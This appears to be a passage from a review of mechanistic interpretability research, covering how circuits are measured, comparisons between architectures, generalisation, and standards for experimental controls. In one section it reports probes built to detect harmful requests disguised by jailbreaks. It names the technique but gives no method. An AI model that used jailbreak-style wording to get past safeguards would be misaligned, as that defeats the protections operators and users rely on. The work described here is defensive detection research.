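Suppose the original bits are 110, the donor bits are 100 and the remaining bits are 010. The original string contains three ones, which is odd, and the donor's version contains two, which is even. If the network answers "even", the replaced units carried the information it needed. A network's circuit size is the smallest number of units that can be replaced to produce the right answer for the donor's version in more than 90% of the 512 possible combinations. Ten networks had a circuit of two units, nineteen had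 three and one had four.

In half of the combinations, the original and donor bits are both odd or both even, so the correct answer is the same whether or not the replacement has any effect. If the replacement never disturbs those cases, it can meet the 90% threshold by succeeding in only 80% of the cases where the answer should change.

A threshold can also make similar networks look different. If the threshold is 90%, and the best pair of units succeeds 91% of the time in one network and 89% in another, the first network's circuit has two units and the second's has at least three. He et al. found similar differences within individual networks, ten of which changed circuit size during training while their accuracy stayed the same.

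The same pattern appears in language models. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2-small needed three attention heads, while each of five models with the same design needed two. Those five differed only in their random seeds. At a stricter threshold of 95%, some of them needed two heads and others needed three. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. In a family of newer models that recalled countries' capitals almost perfectly, the smallest and largest models needed three heads and the middle one needed two.

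He and colleagues also calculated how much evidence a claim about a circuit requires. Suppose a set of components succeeds with probability μ, and a researcher wants to establish that μ is above a threshold τ. The average number of interventions must be at least

ln(1/α) / [μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))]

where α is the accepted risk of confirming a false claim. With α at 5% and τ at 90%, a set that succeeds 95% of the time needs at least 180 interventions, and one that succeeds 91% of the time needs about 5,200. In practice, their tests took between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

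Many researchers test every candidate set on a fixed batch of prompts and report the best score. The best of many scores is partly luck, so this method can confirm false claims. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, the method confirmed it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

Calling a component "sufficient" in an architecture paper is a much weaker claim than calling it "the mechanism". A researcher can show that some set of three heads is enough with one example, but showing that no smaller set would do requires ruling out every single head and every pair. In the newer language models, that took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

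### Different circuits with one mechanism

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn against the opposite mistake. They studied how Pythia models copy sequences. Given "A B C D ... A B C", for example, the model should produce D. They used prompts whose tokens varied in how common they were in the training data. To find the connections each model needed, they used an automated method that removes connections one by one, starting with those that seem to matter least. With five models, five types of input and three repetitions, this produced 75 circuits.

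The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and looked different. To test whether the models had specialised machinery for rare words, Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the other types of input. Specialised circuits should have done best on their own type, but the researchers found no reliable advantage. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most types recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

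Repeating the search on the same type of input also produced different circuits, probably because models have several connections that can do the same job. The search keeps only some of them, and small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps.

The tests could have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also can't rule out specialisation in features within a component. But they can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and then detected the difference with the same tests.

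The way researchers score a circuit can hide all this. A common method keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search did not select. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

These findings are compatible with those of He and colleagues, who compared different networks and tested every set of hidden units, so an unreliable search can't explain what He and colleagues found. The two papers also use "mechanism" differently. For He and colleagues, any difference in the causal relations between a network's parts is a difference in mechanism. Makou and colleagues mean something closer to an algorithm. Two units in one network might carry the same odd-or-even signal that another network spreads over three. Counting units therefore can't show whether the networks use different algorithms, which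 is usually the more important question when comparing architectures.

### How architectures store an association

A better comparison follows the same piece of information through each network. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, did this for associative recall. The model sees pairs of keys and values, followed by one of the keys, and must produce its value:

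A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

Arora and colleagues compared ordinary attention in two-layer models with several alternatives that need less compute, including state space models, which summarise earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. They corrupted the key C where it first appears, then restored the original activations between the layers, one token at a time. If restoring them at C's value, 3, repairs the answer, the first layer must have stored information about C there for the second layer to use, a two-step method called induction. If restoring them at the final C repairs the answer, the first layer has already retrieved the value.

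The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for the largest models.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Attention and Based store the association at the value, while Mamba and DeltaNet do everything in the first layer.

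The contrast became less sharp when Arora and colleagues looked inside that layer in Mamba. The layer contains a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. In most of the successful models, this convolution moved information about the key to the next key (from C to F in the example), and the rest of the layer then used it for retrieval. They conclude that Mamba also performs a kind of induction, within one layer. As with the circuits for rare and common tokens, the apparent difference in mechanism depended partly on how detailed the analysis was.

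Mamba trained without its convolutions is an unusually clear example of a baseline that finds another solution. It fails on ordinary recall, so B is large there. On a second task, where keys and values are linked by a tree and needn't be next to each other, it still reached 93.4%, slightly above Based and somewhat below Mamba with convolutions. When Arora and colleagues repeated their intervention on this version, restoring activations at the value now repaired the answer. The model had learned the two-layer method that attention uses, which the modest loss in accuracy would not have revealed.

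Accuracy does reflect some internal differences. On ordinary recall, the two architectures that store associations at the value also score highest. The second task gives a stronger reason to examine a model's internals, because Mamba matched or beat all the other architectures there while using a different method.

These experiments also show that comparing architectures at only one size can be misleading. At a width of 64, DeltaNet scored 85.3% and Mamba 79.4%. At 128, DeltaNet fell to 55.5% and Mamba rose to 88.7%. DeltaNet recovered at the largest size, so the drop more likely reflects difficult training than a limit of the architecture. It occurred even though Arora and colleagues had tuned the learning rate at every size, which many comparisons don't do.

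### Structure that predicts answers to unfamiliar inputs

Finding structure can be valuable even if a model doesn't depend on it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could classify all the training data correctly by checking either whether a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or whether they were properly nested.

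The string "())(" distinguishes the equal-count rule from the nesting rule because it has two opening and two closing parentheses but isn't properly nested. Li and colleagues measured depth at each position as the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. The depths in this string are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and a string isn't properly nested if its depth ever becomes negative.

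Every model scored at least 99% on familiar strings, so that test barely distinguished them. On 1,000 strings like the one above, some models almost always applied the counting rule and others mostly applied the nesting rule. A model's attention on familiar strings helped predict which rule it would apply. Models with heads that consistently separated positions with negative depth from the rest were more likely to apply the nesting rule. This was also true when Li and colleagues analyzed two-layer and three-layer models separately.

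Replacing all attention weights with equal ones lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average. On the new strings, models with heads that always focused on negative depths got worse, as expected if they used those heads to apply the rule. But models with a more common type of head, which switched its focus according to the depth at the end of the string, often got better. These heads predicted the nesting rule just as well, although the attention patterns in those models seemed to interfere with it.

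The ablation changed every head at once, so it can't show that this type of head caused the interference. It does show that a null result on familiar data is weak evidence about the effect on unfamiliar data. Across models, the correlation between ablation's effects on familiar and unfamiliar data was only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the lost attention on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

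Li and colleagues also tested whether such structures are leftovers from early training. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, tends to remove circuits that no longer help. Some one-layer models trained without it judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone, which looks like a leftover because other one-layer models had used the same shortcut earlier in training. But the switching heads were more common in models trained with weight decay, so Li and colleagues suggest they are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings. "By-product" can therefore mean several things, and varying regularisation, such as weight decay, helps to distinguish them.

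Li and colleagues argue that an interpretation can be worthwhile if it predicts what a model will do, even if it doesn't identify the cause. That seems right, but they needed 270 small models with known behaviour to show that the interpretation was predictive, and a developer with one large model can't run the same check. Nobody built these heads into the models, so the study supports inspecting models more than it supports adding interpretable components to them.

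### Whether interpretability has to prove useful

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposed a stricter test in their 2025 post *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already do something useful that simpler methods can't.

The researchers chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. They hoped a probe limited to a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on the new data. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and one using about 20 did well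 on familiar data but clearly worse on new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests the SAE discarded relevant information. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

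SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find flaws in their data, such as formatting differences that revealed which dataset a prompt came from. Fixing those flaws may have helped the ordinary probes that the SAEs were compared with. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could check data for such flaws about as well. Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, though they still consider SAEs useful for exploring unexpected behaviour.

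Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test wasn't really about SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might lose to an ordinary probe. He argued that nothing guarantees a classifier using a few understandable concepts will work better on new data. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding, for example by removing features they recognise as irrelevant. One of the DeepMind authors replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so failing at it still counts against SAEs. That author's overall judgement of SAEs also rested on several other failures.

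The experiment seems to be good evidence against using SAEs for this purpose, but not strong evidence that the features are meaningless. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier discussion among researchers, proposes a more flexible rule that a research approach should either improve results on some task or come with a clear argument for why it eventually will.

Many interpretability studies also report success. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 200 papers and organises them around improvements to models' alignment, capability and efficiency. The survey is useful evidence against the claim that interpretability has no applications, but because it is organised around applications, it can't show how often similar attempts fail. And an improvement doesn't prove that the interpretation behind it was right. For example, the survey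 includes the paper that introduced ROME, but Hase and colleagues found that ROME's edits work about equally well whether or not causal tracing points to the edited layer.

A paper should have to show a practical benefit if it claims that a component makes a model easier to understand, control or correct, but not if it claims only that a network contains some structure. The claim of a benefit also needs its own baseline. Researchers could compare how well they predict failures or correct errors in networks with and without the component, using the same time and tools for each. In the clinical hazard study, a nearly perfect probe led to few corrected answers, so readable information alone isn't enough.

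### Controls for the specific claim

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard for deciding whether a model uses a particular piece of information. Every intervention needs a control that resembles it as closely as possible but lacks that information. The evidence is then the difference between the two effects:

specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

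Eftekharizadeh added to multiple-choice questions a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models to explain their answers, and tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the added sentence.

In one model, a linear direction predicted the cue very accurately, and intervening on it had a much larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the cue labels and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This direction couldn't represent the cue, but intervening on it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Much of the original effect therefore came from something other than the cue, even though most researchers would probably have accepted the first two results as evidence.

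The scrambled-label test is a stricter control than the random directions used in most of the studies discussed so far, because it accounts for the possibility that the fitting procedure favours directions that matter for the model's output in general. The sizes of the edits also need checking, because two directions of equal length can change the activations by different amounts. In a fourth model, one result passed the scrambled-label test, but the edits differed in size, so Eftekharizadeh treats that result cautiously.

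Failing such a control means only that the claim is "not established". Eftekharizadeh also recommends choosing the intervention site before seeing any results and analysing the final test data only once. Otherwise, researchers can keep trying layers and methods until one appears to work.

Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of what to study (a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a whole population of units) as a hypothesis, and checking which findings persist across training runs and model sizes. They cite an example in which separately trained SAEs found different individual features, but the features covered much the same directions overall. A claim about an architecture should be about the findings that persist. They don't expect every study to answer every question, and they intend researchers to return to their principles repeatedly rather than treat them as a checklist.

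Neither proposal covers B. Before claiming that a component explains a model's performance, a paper should therefore report:

- which of presence, D and B it is claiming, and exactly what the researchers removed or scaled;
- B with an interval, from several training runs of the model and of an equally well-tuned baseline with the same parameters, data and computation;
- results on a test with room for improvement, on unfamiliar inputs, and on a measure of the component's intended job;
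- D with more than one type of replacement, compared with random and scrambled-label controls where they apply, and the size of each edit;
- the effects of the same interventions on the baseline, wherever it has a corresponding part;
- how the researchers chose the component, layer and settings, with results on data they didn't use to choose them;
- when the structure appears during training, and what happens to accuracy if training discourages it.
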